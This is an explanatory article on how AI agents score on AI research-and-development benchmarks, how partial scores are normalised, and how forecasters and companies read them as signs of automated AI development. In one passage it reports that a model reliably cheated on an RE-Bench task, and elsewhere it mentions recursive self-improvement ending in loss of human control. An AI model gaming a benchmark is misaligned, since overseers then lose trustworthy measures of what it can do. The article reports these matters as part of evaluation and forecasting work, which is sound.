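# Progress of AI agents on AI research-and-development tasks, and what partial success on them signals

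## What the tasks are and how they are scored

An AI R&D task is a test drawn from the work of building AI systems. In a typical task, the test-taker gets a slow training script, a graphics processor (GPU) and a few hours to make the script run faster. The test-taker is usually an agent, which is a language model that runs code, reads the results and tries again in a loop, without a person directing each step. Agents often succeed partially, either by beating the solution they started from but falling short of the one experts wrote, or by meeting only some of the requirements. People who study AI progress disagree about how much partial success reveals.

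Safety researchers watch these tasks because AI that improves AI could speed up its own development. Better models would do more of the research, which would produce still better models sooner. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the evaluation group METR, reports that in some economic models this loop compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the far end of this process, recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without help. The company writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

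OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks, which are policies that tie a company's precautions to what its models can do, and all three cover AI research or autonomous work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) proposed its test of paper replication as a measure for all three frameworks. Anthropic now also publishes estimates of how much of its own AI R&D its models perform. The reason it gives, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is that outsiders otherwise cannot see how fast the work is going.

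### The work, and the parts of it that became tests

According to Anthropic, building a large model takes both engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea. Often the same person does both. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight researchers described their work as a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. Coding and debugging took most of their time, even for senior people, while coming up with hypotheses took little. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a way for a model to relate the words of a text to one another with less computation. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, so the way researchers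 divide their time has probably changed a good deal since those interviews.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a finer list, dividing the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. Some of the tasks look nothing like test questions, such as monitoring a training run and fixing problems that arise, keeping a large cluster of processors busy, and deciding whether a training recipe is good enough to try at a larger scale. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 model-development tasks, sampled from its July 2026 records, into 378 still narrower categories, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

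Test builders have covered only some AI research and development work, because they need tasks that fit into a fixed time and that they can score, preferably without a person reading every answer. This rules out watching over a month-long training run, for example. Five kinds of work roughly meet these requirements.

One task is writing kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of a neural network on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. A faster kernel has to give the same output in less time, and KernelBench tests both correctness and speed (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Infrathon*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a related task, in which custom kernels must make a program that replays stock trades run thirty times as fast. The paper puts this at eight hours of work for a human expert.

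Speeding up a training run is the same sort of problem on a larger piece of code. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model a script that trains a small AI system and has it make the script as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with AI models had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data.

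In the third kind of task, the agent improves a trained model. After a language model has learned from a large amount of text, its developers train it further to follow instructions and do useful work. This stage is called post-training. PostTrainBench has agents attempt it on 28 pairings of a model with a benchmark and compares the results with the developers' official versions, according to *NatureBench* (2026).

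Starace and colleagues ask agents to replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. They estimate that replicating one paper would take a human expert at least several days. The agent reads the paper, writes all the code from scratch and reruns the experiments. It is not allowed to look at the original researchers' code.

Finding new methods is the hardest kind of task to turn into a test, because nobody can write down the answer in advance. The usual solution is to give the agent an open problem with a measurable result and let it try any approach. *MLRC-Bench* does this with seven research competitions. The best agent in its first evaluation closed 9.3% of the gap in score between the starting solution and the top human entry.

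*MLAgentBench* appeared in October 2023 with 13 tasks, from raising accuracy on an old image-recognition dataset to recent research problems. In the conference version, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024) found that their best agent succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, with 100% on well-established datasets and 0% on some recent contests. *FML-bench* (2025) notes as a limitation that most of the tasks were single-file scripts. *MLE-bench*, by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. It compares agents with human competitors by awarding bronze, silver or gold medals according to each contest's leaderboard.

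RE-Bench came next, with seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours (Kwa et al.). It compares agents with experts under different time budgets (Hu et al.). PaperBench followed in 2025.

### One optimisation task from start to finish

*Infrathon*, a recent example, is a set of 25 tasks in improving the software that trains and runs AI models, with unusually explicit scoring rules. A task might be to speed up a piece of training code.

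The agent starts in a workspace that holds the code, a note of which files it may change, a GPU and a scoring script with some public test cases. It has 12 hours if the task concerns a single operation and 24 hours if it concerns a larger component or a whole workflow. A sensible agent first runs the unchanged code to get a starting time, then profiles it to see where the time goes. It might find that the processor spends a third of each training step waiting for data, so it rewrites the loading code and runs the script again. If the output is still correct and the time has dropped, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it goes back to the earlier version. Before choosing each step, the model reads the history of all its earlier actions and their results.

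When the agent submits, a separate program called the Controller copies only the files the agent was allowed to change, and a second language model checks them for rule violations. If it finds any, the agent is told why and gets no score. Otherwise, the Judge runs the code in another environment on private tests that the agent cannot see, and returns a score with some diagnostics, which the agent can use as it continues working. If the agent tries to stop early, it is automatically prompted to continue. When the time is up, Hu and colleagues record the run's best valid private score, which may not be the last.

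The private tests stop an agent from tuning its code to the examples it can see. In one *Infrathon* task, the agent writes a program that selects which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. The public tests cover 63 texts, while the private tests cover 1,812 others and include kinds of questions not in the public set. The agent works on one GPU, and the Judge uses seven to check the answer.

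Anthropic calls its speed test a miniature version of an experimental research loop. That description fits the loop itself, but people chose the goal and the measure of success before the agent began, and those choices are a large part of much research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in Kaggle contests, which come with clean problems and clear metrics.

### From a result to a score

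The simplest way to report a speed test is as a multiple of the starting speed. On Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Comparing the models with each other and with the human is informative because they all began from the same code. The figure of 52 is much less informative on its own. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training. If the starting code is carelessly written, an agent can reach a very large multiple with ordinary fixes.

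For this reason many test builders fix two points and measure between them. The baseline is the starting solution that an agent receives or has to beat. The reference solution is a strong one, usually by human experts, that marks full success. The normalised score is the share of the distance between them that the agent covers:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{baseline}}{\text{reference} - \text{baseline}}$$

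An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that matches the reference solution scores 1, or 100%. Making things worse gives a negative score, and beating the reference gives more than 100%. The formula also works when lower numbers are better, as with running times, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

An agent's normalised score depends on the scale used. Suppose a training run takes 100 seconds at the baseline and 25 seconds with the reference solution, and an agent gets it down to 50. The agent has saved 50 of the 75 seconds that the reference saves, so it scores 67%. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the time counts as an equal step, it scores 50%, because it has halved the time once and the reference has halved it twice. The score could equally be based on speed, with the baseline at 1, the agent at 2 and the reference at 4, which would give the agent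 33%.

| Scale | Baseline | Agent | Reference solution | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 100 | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| Logarithm (base 2) of seconds | 6.64 | 5.64 | 4.64 | 50% |
| Speed relative to baseline | 1 | 2 | 4 | 33% |

All three rows correctly describe the same run. Seconds are the natural unit for whoever pays for the GPU. The logarithm of the runtime is probably the better guide to skill, because halving the runtime a second time is rarely easier than the first, even though it saves half as many seconds. A claim that an agent got "two thirds of the way" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale was used.

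The result that counts as 100% differs between benchmarks. In *MLRC-Bench* it is the top human competitor's, and in PostTrainBench it is that of an AI company's official release. For RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues used the average score of people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours. A score of 100% can therefore mean matching a day's work by one expert or matching a company's finished product. Agents can also beat the reference solution, except where the task has a natural ceiling. For example, they can keep reducing a program's running time until the hardware sets a limit.

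Replication doesn't produce a single number that can be placed on a scale, so Starace and colleagues built a checklist for each paper with help from one of its original authors. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 yes-or-no requirements in total, arranged as trees. The score of each branch is the average of the scores below it, weighted by how much each item matters to the paper. Some items require that the code for an experiment looks right, others that the experiment ran, and others that the result matches the published one. If a branch has one item of each kind and the matching result counts double, an agent whose code is right and runs but produces the wrong numbers gets 50% for the branch without replicating the result. Starace and colleagues included the first two kinds of item so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

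The number of attempts also changes a score. Best-of-k means running an agent k times and counting only its best result. If three runs of the training example end at 95, 80 and 50 seconds, the average time of 75 seconds scores 33%, while best-of-3 scores 67%. Chan and colleagues defend the practice for tasks with an automatic metric, because a real user could also run many attempts and keep the best result. The argument holds where the user has a trustworthy score to choose by and can pay for k runs, but it is weaker for work where it is hard to tell a good result from a bad one.

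More attempts also help less than simple arithmetic suggests. On MLE-bench, OpenAI's o1-preview model won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt each and in somewhat over 30% with eight. If every attempt at every contest had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal, eight attempts would have produced one in about 77% of contests. Presumably the agent could win a medal in some contests nearly every time and in many others almost never. Human figures can also be best-of-k. The human figure in PaperBench (Starace et al.) is the best of three attempts.

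Some analysts discard partial credit. Kwa and colleagues scored every result as a success or a failure, using a threshold at roughly human level, so the partial progress of early-2025 models on RE-Bench mostly counted as zero. With a threshold of 25 seconds, the agent that cut the training run from 100 seconds to 50 would have failed. The researchers needed yes-or-no results to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this figure for new models, and many forecasts of when AI will automate its own development start from it.

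## The case that partial success is an early sign of automated AI development

Many people who forecast automated AI development treat an agent's partial success on a research task as a warning. They think an agent that gets most of the way to an expert's solution this year will probably get all the way soon, and that an agent that can finish such tasks is close to doing the job the tasks were drawn from. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked out this view in the most detail. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and it has revised the underlying forecasts several times since.

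### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the similarity between the tests and AI development work. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the technical supplement to the scenario, chose RE-Bench because engineers at AI companies commonly do similar tasks, such as writing training scripts and speeding up neural network code. An agent that does well on it is therefore doing a sample of the real job, so its score is more closely tied to that job than an exam score would be.

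Scores on these tasks also keep rising, and a partial score can already be strong by human standards. In early 2025 the best agent on RE-Bench, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when only the best of several attempts counted (best-of-k). A score of 1 would match the reference solution. The median human expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, so the agent fell well short of the reference solution but nearly matched a professional's day of work.

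Another argument is that full success tends to follow partial success within months. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off near the ceiling, so a middling score suggests that the steep part has begun. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, makes a broader version of this point in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), describing the past decade of AI as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome."

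However, the S-curve is a rough guide to speed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews predictions for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. The best score was 72% when the forecasters began. Some of them argued that benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 88%. The actual score was 81%, so the gain was a little over half of what the median forecast implied.

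The last step in the argument is that partial scores give developers some warning. A pass-or-fail test might show no progress until agents could do the whole job, and by then a company would have no time to secure its models or check what goals they had learned. This is why partial scores matter to people who think developers should act on results that look unimpressive.

### Benchmarks and gaps

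The step from finishing a benchmark to doing the job is the hardest one to defend. *Timelines Forecast* tries to estimate how many months that step will take, using a method it calls "benchmarks and gaps". It forecasts when agents will saturate RE-Bench, lists what still separates such an agent from a working engineer, and adds time for each item.

The end point is a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition covers implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

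Lifland and colleagues used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. They dropped one because an agent can do well on it by luck, which best-of-k exaggerates, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They set saturation at a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of the human attempts and is roughly what they think the best human would average. To find the date, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time:

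$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{U}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $U$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises, and $t_0$ is the date when it is halfway up. Since nobody knows the ceiling, they assumed it was about 2.0, give or take 0.25. The curve then crosses 1.5 sometime in 2026.

They expected an agent at that level to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, but sometimes to do several hours of work nearly alone. Seven gaps remain between that agent and a superhuman coder. The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The column for FutureSearch, a forecasting company, combines the views of two of its forecasters. Each milestone includes the ones above it, so the times add together.

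| Gap | What the AI must now manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects of about a month, with clear instructions and tests, at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Changes of over 20,000 lines in code totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
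| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The 30-fold numbers and 30-fold speed in the definition | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Difficulties nobody has listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. These totals are approximate because the simulation draws each gap from a wide range.

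The estimate for the time-horizon gap relies the most on arithmetic. The forecasters guessed that an agent saturating RE-Bench would complete two-to-three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and that the milestone required handling tasks of around 90 working hours. That gap is about five doublings. At their median guess of three months per doubling, it would take 15 months to close, which is near the simulation's result.

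The estimate for the feedback gap relies much more on intuition. RE-Bench lets an agent check its score at any time, and agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Lifland guessed that removing this feedback and best-of-k would set agents back by 1 to 18 months of progress. He multiplied that by 2 to 10 because many real tasks are far harder to judge than an RE-Bench task without a score. He then cut the result by half or more because an agent that could handle month-long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. His final estimate was 0.8 to 45 months.

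Finally, the simulation converts months of progress at the 2024 pace into calendar time. Better AI speeds up research, so the later gaps take less time than the table shows. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5 times, with the rate rising towards those figures before then. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Adjusting for factors outside the model moved these dates to 2030, 2028 and 2033, respectively.

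### The critics and the reply

Schwarz, a critic who was also a co-author, explains in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* why FutureSearch endorsed the method but arrived at dates years later than the others. The company roughly agreed about when agents would saturate RE-Bench but disagreed about the gaps, above all the feedback gap. If a task takes a person six months, Schwarz argues, developers will struggle to build an AI that can do it in much less than six months, because somebody has to produce example solutions or check the AI's attempts. FutureSearch also doubted that changes to very large codebases are just longer versions of small changes. Nearly all of the disagreement about dates therefore concerned what would happen after agents had fully succeeded on the benchmark, so a perfect score would not have settled it.

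*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a physicist who writes under the name titotal, is harsher. When titotal refitted the RE-Bench data without assuming a ceiling, the curve came out almost flat, as if agents had nearly finished improving. The forecasters could not estimate the ceiling from the data, so they had chosen it themselves. They had reported that moving it by 0.25 changed little, but every value they tried was above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach saturation.

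titotal then read the simulation code and found that it did not use the fitted curve. Each forecaster had typed in a range of saturation dates by hand. Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031, while the curve pointed to between early 2026 and early 2027. As for the gaps, titotal objected that they are guesses about a technology that does not exist, so nobody can check them against data.

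Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He defended the ceiling, arguing that reference solutions already score 1.0, so a curve that levels off at about half of that makes no sense. He also defended adjusting the dates by judgement, but accepted that the write-up should have made this clear. He conceded several other mistakes, paid titotal a $500 bounty, and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's work on time horizons. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. His own May 2025 revision of the model had already moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030, mostly because he had underestimated how much harder each further improvement in software becomes.

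Lifland was right about the ceiling. The missing link between the curve and the simulation is a bigger problem for the warning-sign argument, because without it the agents' partial scores influenced the dates only informally. The forecast rested mostly on judgements about the gaps, and even the list of gaps may be incomplete. A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that this way of forecasting has a poor record in AI because people keep discovering new gaps once the old ones close. A reply said that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously remote from real work, but granted that people once thought chess required general intelligence. The model accounts for undiscovered gaps only in its row for "everything else", where FutureSearch's time estimate is almost three times as long as Lifland's.

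### The models that came next

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting method, which had relied on RE-Bench saturation and a list of gaps, with the AI Futures Model. The new model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best humans in research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. An AI at that level, called a Superhuman AI Researcher, would make human researchers unnecessary. The last stage estimates how quickly such an AI could improve itself.

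With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in late 2031, three to five years later than the old time-horizon model had. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much partly capable AI speeds up research. The old model left out diminishing returns, and a bug inflated the early speed-ups. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need. The project says these corrections changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had.

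The dates still depended heavily on one uncertain input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that one of them, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. It tracks $f$, the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so their effort on each remaining task grows by a factor of

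$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

METR guessed that the automated share of the work, $f$, was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which multiplies the labour people can put into the rest by 1.33 to 2. At 99%, the factor is 100. Overall progress speeds up by less, because research also needs computing power and extra labour brings diminishing returns. This arithmetic supports the view that partial success is an early warning sign, because most of the effect comes from automating the last few per cent of the work. Partial automation should therefore be visible well before the largest gains. METR's median date for 99% automation is mid-2032, but it puts little weight on the exact year because most of the inputs are educated guesses.

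The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved its forecasts earlier, bringing Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they raised the figure to 75% in July.

By August the forecasters wanted a better anchor than time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They assumed that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20x:

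$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That calculation gives May 2028. Its weak point is the starting value. A METR study had found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff had reported about 4x. The same calculation gives May 2029 if it starts from 1.2x and September 2027 if it starts from 4x. After weighing other methods, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

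### The forecast of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo's August forecast had been the group's earliest, with only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

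Their biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this they worked out that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then tried several ways of extending the trend:

- Continuing the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027.
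- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D is automated gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any errors would overturn the main conclusion. The forecast depends heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3.

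The update is both encouraging and awkward for the warning-sign view. Things moved in the direction its holders had expected, but in August the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so they had not learned from years of watching benchmarks how close it was. Their main evidence is now a measurement of the acceleration itself. Scores on AI R&D tasks, which opened the 2025 forecast, are now only supporting evidence.

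### Company thresholds

Company safety policies depend on the same inference, since companies must act on signs that come before full automation to have their precautions ready in time. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the latest being version 3.4 (2026). Over those versions, the part on AI research moved steadily away from test tasks.

Anthropic (2026) lists the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, the company tested for autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it set two thresholds, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for AI that could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. Version 3, from February 2026, sets the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." In April Anthropic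 clarified that this means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals on its public list of safety plans when a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has two levels, one for AI that makes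 AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate and one for AI that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

Test tasks provide part of the evidence on whether models could automate AI development. In 2025 OpenAI reported its models' scores on MLE-bench and PaperBench for this purpose, and Google DeepMind reported RE-Bench results for Gemini 2.5. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that cannot speed up a training script is very unlikely to replace a research team. High scores are much harder to interpret, so a company whose models do well needs other grounds for reassurance.

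In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace its entry-level researchers, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It based this conclusion partly on a survey of its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* asked for a correction because one respondent had never directly said that the model was unlikely to become a drop-in junior researcher within three months. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, so that its precautions would not depend on that judgement alone.

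### What could prove the view wrong

People can test this view against future evidence. In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed what would change his mind about when automation will arrive. He would expect it sooner if benchmark trends held or sped up, and if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. If revenue only doubled, he would expect it later. He also wanted to see how much AI systems gain from extra working time, and how far this still falls short of what people gain.

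His August figures allow a more precise test. If AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, they should be working about five times as fast by June 2027. If the uplift is still near 2x then, the trend will have broken. The November forecast also fails if the leading companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2027, unless the companies or governments have chosen to slow down.

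The strongest evidence against the argument as a whole would be agents saturating one set of AI R&D tasks after another while AI development goes no faster. That would show that the gaps between the tests and the job are wider than the forecasters thought, or that their list missed an important one. The 2025 forecast allowed for long delays. Lifland's range for the feedback gap alone extended to almost four years, so a long delay there would hardly have counted against him.

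## Two cases against that reading

People doubt the warning-sign view for two different reasons. Some think agents are succeeding at a special kind of work, which a computer can grade quickly, and expect the rest of AI research to take much longer to automate. Others think the scores rank models without measuring how far apart they are, and so cannot support a forecast of either early or late automation.

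### Work that a computer can grade

The argument from checkable tasks starts with how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. When a program can do the grading, as with code that has to pass tests, developers can easily repeat this on a huge scale. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. When choosing a research direction, success is both. A team that pursues a new way of training models may wait a year to find out whether it chose well, and it never learns what the ideas it turned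 down would have produced.

A quick score also helps an agent during the task itself. If a kernel takes ten seconds to compile and time, an agent can run more than 4,000 trials in a 12-hour session. Suppose each idea has a 1% chance of working. Three independent trials then have a 3% chance of finding at least one that works, and 300 trials have a 95% chance. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true gain is smaller, but an agent needs little judgement when it can tell good ideas from bad ones by timing them. When each trial is a long training run on thousands of processors, nobody will pay for 300 of them, so whoever picks the experiments has to find a good idea within a few tries.

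Test builders prefer automatic scoring, which biases the benchmarks in the same direction. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. They call a task "messy" if its goal is imprecise, it depends on a lot of context, it involves other people or changing systems, or its success is hard to measure. Evaluations contain very few such tasks. Rising scores therefore come mostly from the kind of work on which agents would improve fastest anyway.

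Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, is the best-known defender of this position. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which Kapoor co-wrote, argues that forecasts of explosive progress depend on agents automating AI research, but that there is little evidence they can do open-ended research. Most evaluations use narrow, verifiable tasks, which exclude open-ended research. Others send AI-written papers to peer reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe agents that tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and dropped their most ambitious targets within a day. When METR added more open-ended tasks to its own tests in November 2026, Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

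Toner and colleagues adapted two pictures of the consequences from Kapoor. One is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole goes faster by

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If 80% of AI development is checkable and AI does that part 100 times as fast, development as a whole goes 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could only make it 5 times as fast. METR's forecasting model uses nearly the same arithmetic, but assumes that the automated share keeps rising until it reaches 99%. In Kapoor's picture, the share stops rising, and the work that people still do limits the overall speed. The other picture is an "expanding pie", in which each time AI takes over some of the work, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

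### Is judgement improving too?

The usual reply is that agents are also getting better at judgement, only later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, examines public models' abilities in this area. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then graded. According to Newsroom America, the designs from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", while those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so a design can apparently clear the bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

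Developers can also try to make judgement checkable. Toner and colleagues describe how AI companies already use language models at massive scale to grade outputs that once needed a person's opinion. If a model could grade research proposals well, developers could use it to train another model to write them. This requires a good grader, though, and when METR had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people.

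Another reply is that agents do succeed mainly at checkable work, but that this is not much comfort. Most of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, yet most also predicted that AI able to solve the existing engineering evaluations would speed up AI R&D significantly. OpenAI now describes a similar division of labour. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI nevertheless believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

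The argument from checkable tasks explains well why agents improved at some tasks before others. It is weaker as a prediction, because it holds only if agents can't learn judgement for years. Nothing about reinforcement learning guarantees that, since a slow or noisy score makes training expensive but not impossible.

### Rankings without distances

Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research group Forethought, published the fullest version of the other objection in August 2026. Lewis starts with temperature, where a step of one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, so it makes sense to compare a rise of 10 degrees with a rise of 20. An extra point on a benchmark may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on its scale. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but that doesn't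 mean they are 50% better.

Lewis argues that using test scores to judge how much better one model is than another takes two inferences, from the score to the skill the test measures, and from that skill to what people care about, such as the ability to do AI research. As long as both relationships are positive, the higher-scoring model is still more likely to be the better one. But one can infer how much better it is only if both relationships are almost as strict as a law of physics. In some parts of research, the last few per cent of reliability may be all that matters, while in others an agent that succeeds one time in twenty may already transform the work.

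Statistical models that combine many benchmarks do not escape the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and fits them to the published scores with

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. With $\alpha$ at 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those distances come from the formula, and Lewis points out that other curves fit the data just as well and give different distances. Replacing each model's index value with its rank leaves the picture nearly unchanged, with a correlation of about 0.97.

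The training run from the first section is a good test of Lewis's claim. Suppose one model leaves the running time at 100 seconds, and the next two models, at six-month intervals, cut it to 50 and then 25. Progress slowed by half if measured in seconds saved, held steady if measured in halvings, and accelerated if measured in speed, which went from 1 to 2 to 4. Forecasts also depend on the scale. Someone who had seen only the first two models and drew a straight line would have expected an agent to reach 25 seconds in another three months, six months or a year, depending on which of these measures they used. Lewis is plainly right on this point, and the problem also affects company policies. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate at which capabilities improve, has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a unit of capability.

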